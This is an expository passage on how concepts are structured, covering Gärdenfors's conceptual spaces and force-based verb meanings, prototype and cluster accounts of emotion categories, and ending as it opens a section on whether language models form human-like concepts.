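In the 1990s, researchers reported that young children learning Korean, Mandarin and the Mayan language Tzeltal knew at least as many verbs as nouns. They thought the structure of these languages makes verbs more frequent and more noticeable. According to *Language as cognitive tool kit* (Gentner, 2016), most later evidence supports an early advantage for nouns across languages. Both sides may be partly right, since a language that makes verbs prominent could shrink the advantage without removing it. Vocabulary counts measure only when children learn words,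 and a child may recognise running long before learning the word for it.

### Concepts as convex regions

If verbs divide up events so freely, a verb may not pick out a cluster at all. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University, has made the most detailed attempt to show that it does. His theory of conceptual spaces, which began with objects and their properties, adds two ideas to the similarity spaces described earlier.

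Gärdenfors groups dimensions into domains. Nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness, so both belong to the same domain, colour. Length belongs to a different domain, because we can give an object's length without giving its colour. An adjective such as "red" usually concerns one domain, whereas a noun such as "apple" combines regions from several, including colour, shape and taste, and includes how they vary together and how much each one matters.

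The second idea is that a natural property is a convex region of its domain, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades are both red, every shade between them must be red too. No language should therefore have a single colour word that means "green or orange". *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) cites Gerhard Jäger's 2010 study of colour words as strong support.

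Convexity follows from one simple way of using prototypes. Suppose a learner puts each point *x* in the category with the nearest prototype, and the prototypes are *p* and *q*. The point belongs with *p* if

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

When we multiply this out, |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2x · (q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

This condition is linear in *x*, so the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. The region on each side of such a boundary is convex. With more than two prototypes, each category is the overlap of several of these regions, and an overlap of convex regions is also convex. Mathematicians call the resulting map a Voronoi tessellation. Gärdenfors suggests that this helps explain how children learn words so quickly. Once a child has learned the prototypes from a few examples, the distances to them determine the category of every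 other point.

The proof depends on measuring distance the same way for every category. In the earlier pizza and quarter example, the better rule took into account that pizzas vary in size and quarters hardly do. Under that rule, a disc slightly smaller than a quarter also counts as a pizza, so the quarters lie between two groups of pizzas and the pizza region is not convex. A category can therefore have a prototype without being convex, so researchers have to test convexity separately.

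### Actions as patterns of forces

In *Using Conceptual Spaces to Model Actions and Events*, Gärdenfors and Warglien (2012) extended the theory to actions. They proposed that people categorise actions largely by the forces they perceive. Someone can walk or run along the same path, but the legs push against the ground differently. Since most actions involve several forces, Gärdenfors and Warglien described an action as a pattern of forces, and an action category as a convex region in the space of such patterns. Gärdenfors stresses that these are forces as the brain represents them, which may differ from the forces of physics.

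In *Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs* (2012), Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera use this space to explain how verbs are related. "Walk" is closer in meaning to "jog" than to "jump" because the force patterns are more alike. Marching, strutting and sauntering occupy smaller regions inside the region for walking, so anyone who is marching is also walking. Similar forces can also explain some metaphors. In a 2009 study, eight-year-olds, but not six-year-olds, did as well as adults at understanding a sentence about a boy who "vacuumed" up spilt milk with his mouth.

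An action is only part of an event. In the two-vector model, an event has at least one object, called the patient, and two vectors, which are arrows with a direction and a length. The force vector represents the cause, and the result vector the change in the patient. Usually an agent produces the force. When Oscar pulls a sledge up a hill, Oscar is the agent, the sledge is the patient, and its change of position is the result. Gravity and friction are counterforces, and the result depends on the sum of all the forces.

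In *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces* (2020), Gärdenfors describes Oscar pushing a table. Suppose friction can resist with up to 150 newtons. If Oscar pushes with 200 newtons, a net force of at least 50 newtons moves the table, and the result vector might be two metres to the east. If he pushes with 100 newtons, friction cancels the force and the result vector has zero length. Oscar has pushed the table in both cases, so "push" describes the force without specifying the result.

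Conversely, "break" describes what happens to the patient but not what causes it, so an event can fit both verbs or only one.

| What happens to a vase | Does someone push it? | Does it break? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone slides it along a shelf with one finger | Yes | No |
| Someone shoves it off the shelf and it shatters | Yes | Yes |
| Someone drops it and it shatters | No | Yes |
| Water freezes inside it and cracks it | No | Yes |

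Breaking is harder to represent as a vector than heating. Heating water from 20 to 80 degrees moves it 60 degrees along one dimension, but breaking a vase turns one piece into several. Warglien and colleagues admit that "break" and "cut" involve changes in how an object's parts are connected, which their basic model can't express. They expected to be able to extend the model.

*From Actions to Effects* (Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien, 2018) suggests that people expect a larger force to have at least as large an effect, and a small change in force to make only a small difference. These expectations help people control their actions, for example when they turn a steering wheel slightly further. But a stick that snaps at 50 newtons stays whole at 49 and ends up in two pieces at 51. Breaking fits the first expectation but not the second, so the model still lacks a good account of "break", one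 of the most familiar result verbs.

### Manner or result, but not both

The linguists Malka Rappaport Hovav and Beth Levin argue that a verb can specify the manner of an action or its result, but not both. "Wipe" is a manner verb, because someone can wipe a table without removing any marks. "Clean" is a result verb, because someone can clean a bath by scrubbing it, by pouring bleach into it or, in one of their examples, by saying a magic chant. The two kinds of verb also differ in grammar. We can add different results to the manner verb "steam" and say that Oscar steamed a tablecloth flat or stiff, but we can't use the result verb "break" to say that Tracy "broke the dishes off the table".

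Warglien and colleagues explain the pattern with their single-domain constraint, under which a verb's meaning is a convex region of vectors in one domain. The meanings of manner verbs lie in the force domain, and those of result verbs lie in a domain such as location or temperature. The constraint also rules out a verb that means "walk and burn", because it would need two domains, and one that means "crawl or run", because its region would not be convex.

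They suggest that this is because a verb covering both a force and the movement it causes would be hard to learn. People have a good sense of the forces their arms exert and of how objects move, but the connection between the two is unreliable because friction, weight and other people also affect the movement. When two kinds of change reliably go together, speakers can treat them as one. A fruit's colour and taste change together, so "ripen" can cover both.

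"Climb" looks like an exception, because it seems to combine upward movement with clambering. But people can also climb down a mountain or along a rope. Warglien and colleagues therefore say that climbing requires an upward force, which usually but not always produces upward movement. Krifka, in *Some Remarks on Event Structure, Conceptual Spaces and the Semantics of Verbs*, agrees that the force is what matters, and quotes a computer game guide that uses "climb the well" to mean climbing down it. He also found that "climb down" became more than ten times as frequent in English books between 1850 and 1910, while "climb up" became only slightly more common.

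Force alone does not separate every pair of manner verbs. The psychologist Phillip Wolff objected that pushing and pulling can exert the same force on an object. In *Replies to comments* (2012), Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera answer that the agent is behind the object when pushing and in front of it when pulling. The agent's location does separate the two verbs, but adding it makes it harder to maintain that "push" depends on the force domain alone.

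### Recognising and naming actions

The force account assumes that people can perceive forces by watching movement. In the 1970s, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them in the dark so that only the lights were visible. A still frame looks like a scatter of dots, but once the dots move, viewers immediately see a person walking or dancing. Sverker Runeson later argued that a body's movements contain enough information to identify the forces behind them. He and Gunilla Frykholm showed in 1981 that people can judge how heavy a box is from the moving lights on the person lifting it.

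Movement gives information about force because force equals mass times acceleration, and acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. If a light is at 0, 1 and 4 metres at the start of three successive seconds, its average speed rises from 1 to 3 metres per second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. In *How can robots generalize actions?*, Gärdenfors relies on this reasoning when he claims that people recognise an action by the forces that produce it. The experiments with lights show that people can identify many actions from movement alone. They are weaker evidence that people sort actions by force, since people could form the same categories by comparing the movements directly.

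There is better evidence that action categories have the structure Rosch found for objects. Gärdenfors reports that Paul Hemeren and the psychologist Barbara Malt found similar typicality effects and a similar hierarchy of general and specific categories for actions.

Malt and her colleagues asked whether different languages draw the line between walking and running in the same place. In 2008, they filmed a student on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes, and showed the clips to speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese. People switch abruptly from walking to running as they speed up, because the two gaits have different mechanics. Viewers' similarity judgments reflected this break, and all four languages had different words for the gaits on either side of it. Speakers also largely agreed across languages about which clips were the best examples.

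The treadmill study tested movements with a natural gap between them, so agreement there is not very surprising. In 2014, the group showed speakers of the same four languages 36 clips of people moving in a wider variety of ways. The languages still tended to group movements that looked alike, and differed mostly in how many distinctions they made.

For a 2008 study, Asifa Majid, James Boster and Melissa Bowerman showed speakers of 28 languages 61 short films, most of them of someone cutting, breaking or tearing something, and recorded the verbs they used. The researchers counted two films as similar if speakers of many languages used the same verb for both. The languages had different numbers of categories and different boundaries between them, but the dimensions that distinguished the categories were largely the same. The most important was how predictable the place of separation was. Slicing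 a carrot with a knife is at one end, because the knife determines where the carrot divides, and smashing a plate with a hammer is at the other.

These results qualify Gentner's claim about variation. Verbs differ between languages, but within a space of similarities that speakers seem to share. The results fit the two-vector model less well. The main dimension in Majid's study depends on how closely the action controls the result, and the single-domain constraint was supposed to exclude that relation between force and result from the meaning of verbs.

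### Persuading, buying and running in circles

Kracht and Klein object in *Against the single-domain constraint* that learning can explain only a tendency. If the connection between force and result is merely hard to learn, some verbs should include both, especially verbs with a simple result. They give several examples, mostly from German. The verb *drängen* ("urge") specifies pressure and leaves the outcome open, so diplomats can urge a government unsuccessfully. But nobody can persuade (*überreden*) someone unsuccessfully, so that verb must include the result. It also includes the manner, because it sounds wrong to say that a woman persuaded a man through years of silence.

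They make the same argument about "buy" and "inherit". Both verbs entail that something changes owner, but buying also requires payment and inheriting requires a death. Speakers can't cancel either the change of owner or the way it happens. Saying that someone managed to buy a bag for free is as odd as saying that he bought a house without any change of ownership.

Warglien and colleagues reply that "persuade" needs a second verb, as in "Tim persuaded Tom to sell the car", where "persuade" gives the manner and "sell" gives the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because "urge" also takes a second verb, yet "Tim urged Tom to sell the car" doesn't imply that Tom sold it. The implication that he did must come from "persuade". Warglien and colleagues treat buying as two linked descriptions, one of the intended result and one of how the buyer achieves it, so they seem to concede that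 one verb can convey both manner and result.

They do accept a weaker version of the rule, in which each verb has a manner or a result as its default meaning, and the other can become an established second meaning. They also accept Kracht and Klein's suggestion that difficulty of learning explains both the tendency and its exceptions. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, but it needs a test for which meaning is the default, and they acknowledge they don't have one.

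A second group of objections concerns time. A result vector connects a starting point to an end point, so it is the same for someone who runs around a track once and someone who runs around it twice. Kracht and Klein also mention a ship that turns slightly left and right as it sails north. No single fixed vector describes that motion, although sailors have a word for it, "yawing".

Krifka points out that ordinary sentences depend on such differences. If Mary walks a three-kilometre route there and back, she may have walked three kilometres in one sense and six in another. He proposes adding a time to each end of the vector, so that ⟨s₀, t₀, s₁, t₁⟩ means that something was in state s₀ at time t₀ and in state s₁ at a later time t₁.

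Warglien and colleagues answer that they can break a path into a chain of short vectors, whose order shows what came first. They can then count laps or changes of direction without mentioning time. But order does not determine speed, because the same chain could describe a walk of ten minutes or an hour. Force patterns also need timing, as when a cyclist's two feet push half a turn apart. Elsewhere in their reply, they accept that the meanings of some verbs and adverbs must include time.

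They answer another of Krifka's examples better. They had said that a path across a park must stay inside it, but Krifka points out that someone can cross a park even if their route briefly leaves it. They reply that crossing a park is a category with a prototype, probably the straightest route from gate to gate, and that a small detour is just a less typical case. Krifka's most general complaint is that they do not show how the vectors combine with the meanings of other words to give the meaning of a sentence, and they leave that for later work.

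By 2024, Gärdenfors had extended the single-domain thesis to adjectives, prepositions and most adverbs, leaving nouns as the only major exception. He isn't certain how widely the thesis applies, and recommends it mainly as a rule that children follow without realising it. Under this rule, a child who hears a new word that isn't a noun looks for its meaning in one domain. Gärdenfors says the thesis could be true of the first words children learn even if it fails for adult vocabulary.

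That version is testable only if researchers can identify domains independently. Ripeness counts as one domain because colour and taste change together. Payment and change of ownership also go together, so someone could propose a domain of purchases so that "buy" fits the rule. If any reliable combination can become a domain, the thesis rules out very little.

### Murder, theft and promises

Many actions depend on what the agent is trying to do. A child and a plumber may both hammer on a radiator, the child to make a noise and the plumber to repair it. To represent this, Warglien and colleagues give the agent a goal space, which in the simplest case is the set of outcomes the agent wants. An explosion can kill a man but can't murder him, because "kill" requires only that someone dies, while "murder" also requires a killer who wanted the death.

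However, a goal is not enough to define murder. A soldier may intentionally kill an enemy in battle without committing murder, because the law treats that killing differently, even if the forces, the death and the immediate goal are the same as in a murder.

Stealing shows this problem even more clearly. A person taking a book from a shelf can move their hand and the book in the same way whether they own the book, have borrowed it or are stealing it. Whether it is theft depends on whether the taker has a right to the book or permission to take it. These are relations between people and property, as in Gentner's example of robbery. We can't define theft as a change of ownership, because a stolen book still belongs to its original owner.

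The physical action hardly matters to whether someone has made a promise. People can make the same promise by speaking, nodding or signing a letter, which have very different force patterns, and someone can say "I'll be there at six" as a promise or as a prediction. Warglien and colleagues allow for social "forces" such as commands and threats, and Gärdenfors and colleagues suggest that these can also have larger effects as they get stronger, as when a more unfair offer causes more resentment. This works for threats, which can be more or less frightening, but not for promises, because saying a promise more loudly does not increase the obligation.

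A defender of the model could give obligations their own domain and treat a promise as a result vector from being free to being bound. That would describe the change but not its cause, which is a social rule about which words and gestures count. Such a rule can override the agent's intention. Kracht and Klein point out that a person can buy something by scratching their head at the wrong moment in an auction. Warglien and colleagues reply that "buy" originally required an intention and that speakers later extended it to accidents. That may be true of the word's history, but the auction's rules still make the gesture a purchase.

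Social actions still have typical and untypical cases. Taking a wallet from a stranger's bag seems a better example of stealing than keeping a library book for years. But the two cases are similar because of ownership and permission, which can't be seen in the movements. To learn the category from examples, someone would have to know or work out who owned what and who had agreed to what.

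## Do emotions form clusters?

A frightened person may run, freeze or attack, so an onlooker can't always tell fear from anger by what someone does. Thefts and promises are also hard to identify from behavior alone. But emotions also involve changes in the body and brain that researchers can measure, and these might reveal a pattern that an onlooker would miss.

We can ask whether the concept of fear has a prototype, so that people judge some cases to be better examples than others. We can also ask whether episodes of fear resemble each other, and differ from episodes of anger, in the body, face or brain. The answers could be different. Clore and Ortony (1991), in *What More Is There to Emotion Concepts Than Prototypes?*, point out that psychologists learned nothing about birds when they discovered that people consider robins better examples of birds than chickens are.

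### Better and worse examples of an emotion

In 1984, Beverley Fehr and James Russell published seven studies that applied Rosch's methods to emotions. Many psychologists had tried to define emotion, but they had not agreed on a definition. Fehr and Russell found that people could reliably rank emotions such as happiness, love, anger, fear, awe, respect and envy from better to poorer examples. The better examples came to mind more readily when people listed emotions. People were also more likely to answer "emotion" when asked what sort of thing a better example was, and could more easily substitute its name for the word "emotion" in a sentence.

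Fehr's 1982 thesis, *Prototype categorization of emotion*, describes six studies. People who listed emotions tended to start with happiness, anger and sadness, and mentioned respect, awe and boredom later and less often. People were also quicker to confirm that something was an emotion if it was a typical one. Fehr then asked people for the attributes of twenty emotions, calculated family resemblance scores as Rosch and Mervis had done for fruit and vehicles, and found that the more typical emotions shared more attributes with the others.

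Fehr and Russell concluded that being an emotion is a matter of degree and that no sharp boundary separates emotions from other states. The rankings alone can't establish this, because people also rank odd numbers as better or worse examples, even though every whole number is either odd or even. But the rankings show that people can use the concept of emotion in an orderly way without being able to define it.

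A later study, *Your words went straight to my heart*, reports that the most typical emotion words describe intense experiences, pleasant or unpleasant, especially brief ones. Typicality therefore seems to depend more on closeness to an ideal than on closeness to an average. Oliveira, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Are discrete emotions goal-derived or taxonomic categories?*, report that earlier studies of facial expressions also found signs of typicality based on ideals, as in Barsalou's goal-derived categories.

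### Scripts and family trees

An emotion unfolds over time, so its prototype has to include a sequence of events. In 1987, Phillip Shaver and three colleagues proposed that people know each common emotion as a script of its typical causes, the feelings and behaviour that follow, and the consequences. They collected written accounts of emotional episodes and looked for features that recurred in accounts of fear, sadness, anger, joy and love. The sadness script includes frowning or pouting, a drooping posture and crying, according to *Prototype views of emotion concepts*, on the website for the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*.

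Shaver's group also asked people to sort emotion words by similarity, and used a computer to arrange the words in a tree. The top of the tree separates positive emotions from negative ones. Below that are love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear, and at the bottom are 25 groups of near-synonyms. The group compared the six emotions in the middle to everyday categories like "chair", which are more specific than "furniture" but less specific than "kitchen chair".

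The tree does not show that people's concepts form one, because hierarchical clustering would produce a tree even if the words were scattered at random. The method starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. Fehr found that people who were asked for types of anger or happiness had to invent phrases and rarely invented the same ones, whereas apples have kinds with established names, such as Granny Smith.

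Russell and Fehr (1994), in *Fuzzy Concepts in a Fuzzy Hierarchy*, argue that kinds of anger don't form a true hierarchy. In a true hierarchy, every member of a lower category also belongs to the higher one, as every Granny Smith is an apple. If jealousy were a kind of anger in this sense, nobody could be jealous without being angry, but someone can be jealous and feel only sad.

### Does anger have a definition?

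Russell defended the prototype approach again in a 1991 article. He objected to definitions of emotions partly because psychologists couldn't agree on any. He offered a script for anger, in which someone intentionally harms a person, who then scowls, feels tense, wants revenge, loses control and strikes back. An episode counts as anger if it resembles the script closely enough.

Clore and Ortony agreed that people have such prototypes but thought people use them mainly to identify cases quickly. In their example, people know that a typical great-grandmother has silvery hair because she is old, and that she is old because it takes several generations to become one. Someone who had only the prototype couldn't explain why her hair is silvery, and might refuse to believe that a tall, athletic woman of seventy was a great-grandmother.

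This is close to the dual theory that Armstrong and colleagues had outlined for the concept of a grandmother, and it also works best when people can state the definition. Clore and Ortony proposed only one necessary condition for anger, that the person perceives an injustice or a blameworthy act. They argued that most of Russell's other features fit only intense anger. Mild irritation needn't involve scowling or a wish for revenge, and large studies had found that angry people are seldom aggressive.

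The condition is plausible but isn't a full definition, because a judge can recognise a blameworthy act without getting angry. It is also hard to test. People get angry with printers and the weather, although neither can be at fault. Clore and Ortony could answer that these people briefly treat the printer as if it were at fault. But if their anger is the only evidence of this, no example could count against the claim.

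Clore and Ortony's reply to Russell's point about disagreement is stronger. Psychologists don't agree on the script for anger either, and the prototype may differ between cultures, groups within a culture, and individuals. Disagreement therefore gives no reason to prefer scripts to definitions. A prototype theorist can accept these differences, since people with different experiences should form different summaries, but must then explain how people can still talk about the same emotion.

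### Emotion words in other languages

If people learn emotion concepts from experience, those concepts may depend on the language they hear. Some anthropologists hold that emotion words seldom have equivalents in other languages. *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison, 1999) mentions several differences. Tahitians use general terms, such as feeling ill, troubled or tired, for what English speakers would call sadness. Arawak has no word for disgust, and its speakers say instead that something smells bad or evil. Cree has about thirty verbs for anger with different causes, including one for anger at an insult and one for anger from walking.

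Hupka and his colleagues think the similarities between languages are greater. They cite a 1997 study by Romney, Moore and Rusch, in which Americans and Japanese people judged how similar 15 emotion terms were to each other. The two groups shared 66% of the structure in these judgments, and only 6% was specific to one culture. Differences between people in the same culture made up 9%, more than the differences between the two cultures, and measurement error made up the remaining 19%.

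Hupka and colleagues searched dictionaries of other languages for equivalents of the 25 groups of English words that Shaver's team had found. Anger and guilt were the most widespread, followed by adoration, alarm, amusement and depression. Assuming that the most widespread categories are the oldest, Hupka and colleagues inferred that most languages had named emotions in roughly this order.

But a search that starts from English categories can't find a category that English lacks. Hupka and colleagues also counted a language as having a category if they found an equivalent for just one of its words. Two languages could pass this test even if the boundary between anger and sadness falls in a different place in each.

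Studies that start from speakers' own judgments avoid some of these problems. *Networks of Emotion Concepts* reports that earlier work had found the same five basic categories (love, happiness, anger, sadness, and anxiety or fear) in American English, Indonesian and Basque. Its own analysis of Finnish let a word belong to several groups. Happiness, anger and sadness were clearly distinct, but fear appeared only as a subgroup of a larger group for distress and sadness. These results suggest that emotion concepts are broadly similar across several languages, but they don't show whether episodes of emotion form groups.

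### Looking for fingerprints in the body

Many psychologists have expected each basic emotion to have its own pattern in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, breathing and sweating. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, call this the fingerprint hypothesis. Two prints from one finger differ with pressure and surface but still identify the same person. Likewise, two episodes of anger could differ somewhat and still share a pattern that distinguishes anger from fear.

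The rival population hypothesis comes from Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. On this view, the body prepares for whatever action the situation requires. Someone who shouts in anger needs a different heart rate from someone who freezes in anger, so bodily changes should vary widely within an emotion and overlap between emotions. People group these varied episodes together because the grouping serves some purpose. The hypothesis is modeled on Darwin's view of a species as a population of differing individuals without a common essence.

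Siegel and colleagues tested these hypotheses by combining the results of 202 laboratory studies. In each, researchers induced emotions in adults, for example with films or imagined scenes, and measured their bodily responses. Emotions affected the body, with average increases in 59.4% of the measures. But the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

Results for the same emotion also varied from study to study. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each study tests different people. I² is the percentage of the variation that chance cannot explain. In Siegel's analysis, 54% of the average effects had an I² of about 30% or more, which is considered at least moderate. The method of inducing the emotion explained little of this variation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, made the average effects even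 smaller.

A defender of fingerprints can object that a film clip doesn't produce real terror. The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that the patterns appear clearly only when an emotion is strong enough, as it often is outside the laboratory. He may be right, but then the laboratory studies that seemed to support fingerprints would also be weaker evidence. Siegel and colleagues complain that researchers have dismissed failures to find a fingerprint as error for so long that the hypothesis has become difficult to refute.

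The population hypothesis faces a similar risk, because any inconsistent result seems to fit it. Its predictions are more useful when it specifies what the variation depends on. In *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios*, 85 adults chose descriptions of how they would react to 29 threats, which differed in features such as danger and ease of escape. A decision tree used these features to predict the most common reaction to each threat, and it also worked for a second group of 22 people. Reactions to threats can therefore vary and still be predictable, though people may not act as they expect to. *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent* (McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues, 2024) compared statistical models of bodily responses and found that the patterns in fear depend on both the situation and the person.

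These findings leave open an intermediate possibility, that fear has several bodily patterns instead of one. Anderson's rational model can attach one word to several clusters, as with "bird" for the songbirds, the penguin and the ostrich. Such a category would be easy to learn if each cluster contained only cases of fear, but much harder if freezing in fear and freezing in anger had the same effect on the heart, because both could then fall into the same cluster.

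### Sorting episodes with and without labels

Several research groups have reported that computers can recognise emotions from brain scans or bodily measurements, which seems to contradict Siegel's results. These groups usually train a classifier on labelled examples, then use it to label new ones. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) did this with three datasets. They also ran clustering programs on the same data, which look for groups without using labels.

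In the first set, 16 people lay in a brain scanner and imagined themselves in 90 short scenes, hearing each one twice. The experimenters had written the scenes to evoke happiness, sadness or fear, including unusual cases such as unpleasant happiness. In the second, 46 people wore heart monitors in daily life for 14 days. Whenever their heart rhythm changed markedly while they weren't moving, a phone prompted them to name their emotions in their own words. The third set contained people's ratings of film clips.

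| Data | Labels | Accuracy of the classifier | Groups found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Happiness, sadness, fear | 46% (chance: 33%) | One to three per person, with the emotions mixed |
| Heart measurements | Each person's three most used emotion words | 47% (above chance) | Number varied by person, with the words mixed |
| Ratings of film clips | Nine emotion words | 47% (chance: 11%) | Three, one of which mixed six of the nine emotions |

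The classifiers beat chance every time, so the data contained some information about the labels. But the groups the clustering programs found did not match the emotions. For eight of the sixteen people scanned, the best solution was a single group.

The two methods can disagree because they find different patterns. Suppose a person's heart beats 70 times a minute when they are sad and sitting, and 90 times when they are sad and standing. When they are afraid instead, it beats 4 more times a minute in either position. The possible values are 70, 74, 90 and 94. A program that sorts these values into two groups will put 70 with 74 and 90 with 94, so it will separate sitting from standing, and each group will contain both emotions. A classifier trained on values labeled by emotion can learn that 74 and 94 mean fear. Both the clusters and the effect of fear on the heart would be real.

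Emotions could therefore make a consistent difference to the body even though clustering fails. A classifier can also succeed at telling emotions apart when they don't form clusters. For example, a classifier could learn to separate books of more than 300 pages from shorter ones even if book lengths are spread evenly. It needs only a measurable difference that goes with the labels, and whoever supplies the labels decides where the boundary is.

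Azari and colleagues checked whether their clustering method was sensitive enough by testing it on artificial brain scans. They gave each emotion its own set of active regions and added random noise. The method still recovered the emotions better than chance when the noise was very strong. This is a useful check, but the artificial scans contained only emotion and noise. Real scans also reflect what a person is imagining, hearing and remembering, and any of these could produce larger groups that hide the emotions.

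The rule for choosing the number of groups also favours simple solutions. It picks the solution with the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here *k* is the number of quantities the program estimates, *n* is the number of episodes, and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting solution. Each person heard 180 scenes, and ln(180) is about 5.2. If the program describes each scan with ten numbers, another group requires at least ten more estimates, which add at least 52 to the BIC. The extra group is worthwhile only if it raises ln(L) by more than 26. This penalty guards against finding imaginary groups, but it can also miss real ones that differ only slightly.

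Azari and colleagues leave open whether the emotion labels are right but the measurements too poor, or whether the labels don't correspond to stable categories in the body. They do so even though Barrett, a co-author, favours the second explanation. The accuracy figures still count against a strong version of the fingerprint hypothesis, because a classifier that is wrong about more than half of the scenes has not found a pattern as reliable as a fingerprint. A better classifier or scanner might find one.

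### Twenty-seven dimensions of feeling

The film ratings in Azari's third set came from Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who had used them in 2017 to reach a very different conclusion. Their 853 participants watched short clips from a collection of 2,185. Some said which of 34 emotions each clip made them feel, and others rated their feelings on 14 general scales, such as valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up someone feels). Cowen and Keltner reported 27 distinct categories of emotion, with gradual transitions between them.

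In a published comment, Barrett and three colleagues took this to mean that feelings form 27 clusters. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that they had found 27 dimensions. The number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of clusters. Colours vary along three dimensions with no gaps between them, while coins can form several clusters by weight alone. According to Cowen and Keltner, reported feelings are neither neatly clustered nor evenly spread, and fear, for example, passes gradually into disgust. The confusion is understandable because the title of their 2017 paper included the phrase "27 distinct categories".

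Barrett's group also objected that the method could only confirm categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. Cowen and Keltner had looked for combinations of the 34 ratings on which separate sets of viewers agreed, and counted each independent combination as a dimension. They reply that this method discovers dimensions, because the researchers don't specify how many there are or which clips belong together. That is true, but the objection also has merit, because the method can never find more dimensions than there are words on the list. The figure of 27 therefore depends partly on the choice of 34 words, and Cowen and Keltner describe it as a minimum.

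The gradients also need careful interpretation, because the ratings were averages over several viewers. If half the viewers of a clip feel only fear and the other half feel only disgust, the clip's average falls midway between the two emotions, even though nobody felt a mixture. Labov's cups raised the same problem. Researchers would have to study each viewer's ratings separately to find out whether feelings shade into each other.

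Azari and colleagues looked for clusters in the 34 emotion ratings but could not reduce them to a smaller number of separate groups. They also found that only 41.6% of the clips matched a single emotion, whereas Cowen and Keltner had reported significant agreement between viewers on 75%. These percentages measure different things, and the lower one is weak evidence of how far viewers agreed. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with its highest-rated emotion, then kept only the nine emotions that came top for at least 2.9% of clips. A clip that every viewer found surprising would therefore not count towards the 41.6% if few other clips were surprising.

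Cowen and Keltner have better support for another claim, that the 34 emotion words captured most of the information in the 14 general scales, while the scales missed much of the information in the words. Two clips can be equally unpleasant and stirring yet reliably make people report different emotions. Valence and arousal still seem to matter to how people organise their knowledge of emotions. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment that placed faces and phrases on a map with valence and arousal as its axes. The researchers calculated the direction from one item to the next and looked for brain activity that rises and falls six times over a full circle of directions, a pattern associated with the cells that help animals find their way. Such a map would be part of what people know about emotions,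 and could exist even if episodes of an emotion shared no bodily pattern.

### How a child could learn what "angry" means

If angry people don't share an expression or a heart rate, a child has to learn the word "angry" from something else. In *Developing an Understanding of Emotion Categories*, Hoemann, Wu and colleagues (2020) propose that emotion categories are abstract, like food. Apples and grasshoppers look nothing alike, but both are food for people who eat them. A dandelion can be food in a salad, a weed in a lawn or a flower in a bouquet. In the same way, episodes of anger belong together because of the function they serve. Anger may help someone win a negotiation, appear powerful under threat or belong to a group of people acting together.

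Babies of four or five months can tell a posed smile from a posed frown. This seems to contradict the proposal, because it suggests that they learn emotions as visible patterns and add the rest later. Hoemann and colleagues reply that babies may be responding to something simpler, since in some photographs the smiling face shows its teeth and the scowling face does not. Older infants avoid an unfamiliar object if a parent reacts to it with alarm, but they need only recognise that the reaction is negative. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of meanings, can still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones after they can no longer identify specific emotions.

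Studies of objects suggest that names could help children learn emotion categories. Infants will group objects that look different if an adult gives them the same name, and will treat identical objects as different kinds if their names differ. They learn some unfamiliar spatial relations only when someone names them. A child who hears "angry" applied to a shout, a cold silence and a sarcastic laugh therefore has a reason to look for something the three have in common. The variety of these examples may even help. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, people gave a new word a broader meaning when it was applied to three different breeds of dog than when it was applied to three Dalmatians, and Hoemann and colleagues cite evidence that infants sometimes learn words better from varied examples.

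But emotions are probably harder to learn than objects. A child can pick up a cup, turn it over and drink from it while an adult repeats the word. An episode of anger may be over in a minute, and the child can't see the angry person's goal. To work out why someone is angry, the child has to know what happened earlier and what that person wanted, so the context matters as much as the word. Hoemann and colleagues take most of their evidence about words from studies of objects, so the idea that words do the same for emotions remains a hypothesis.

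Their proposal also has a theoretical gap. They do not expect anger to have one function in every situation, so it is unclear why winning a negotiation and facing down a threat belong in the same category, except that adults use one word for both. Children can evidently recognise anger in new situations, which they could not do if they had learned only a list of approved ones. Clore and Ortony's suggestion could fill the gap, because someone in either situation may think that another person is treating them unfairly.

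If so, a cluster theorist could argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong dimensions. Episodes of anger might be scattered in heart rate and breathing, but close together once the dimensions include blame, goals and expectations. Azari and colleagues recommend that future studies record such features alongside bodily ones. *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* reports a similar study of emotions evoked by films, which covered 32 features of emotional experience as well as heart and breathing rates. Hierarchical clustering produced four groups: pleasant feelings, distress (fear, disgust and anxiety), annoyance (anger and sadness), and surprise.

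The researchers clustered the average profile of each emotion, which cannot show whether individual episodes would form the same groups. If half of all episodes of fear raised the heart rate and half lowered it by the same amount, the average would show no change, even though the heart rate changed in every episode. The four groups are also broader than everyday emotion words. A child who relied only on these groups would have no reason to separate anger from sadness until other people used different words for them.

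## Do language models have concepts structured like ours?

A child learning the word "angry" hears people use it, sees their faces and feels anger too. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns mostly from text. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Nobody gives it a definition of "bird" or shows it a robin. So whether it ends up with anything like a human concept depends partly on how much of a category's structure people put into writing.

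### From neighbouring words to nearby points
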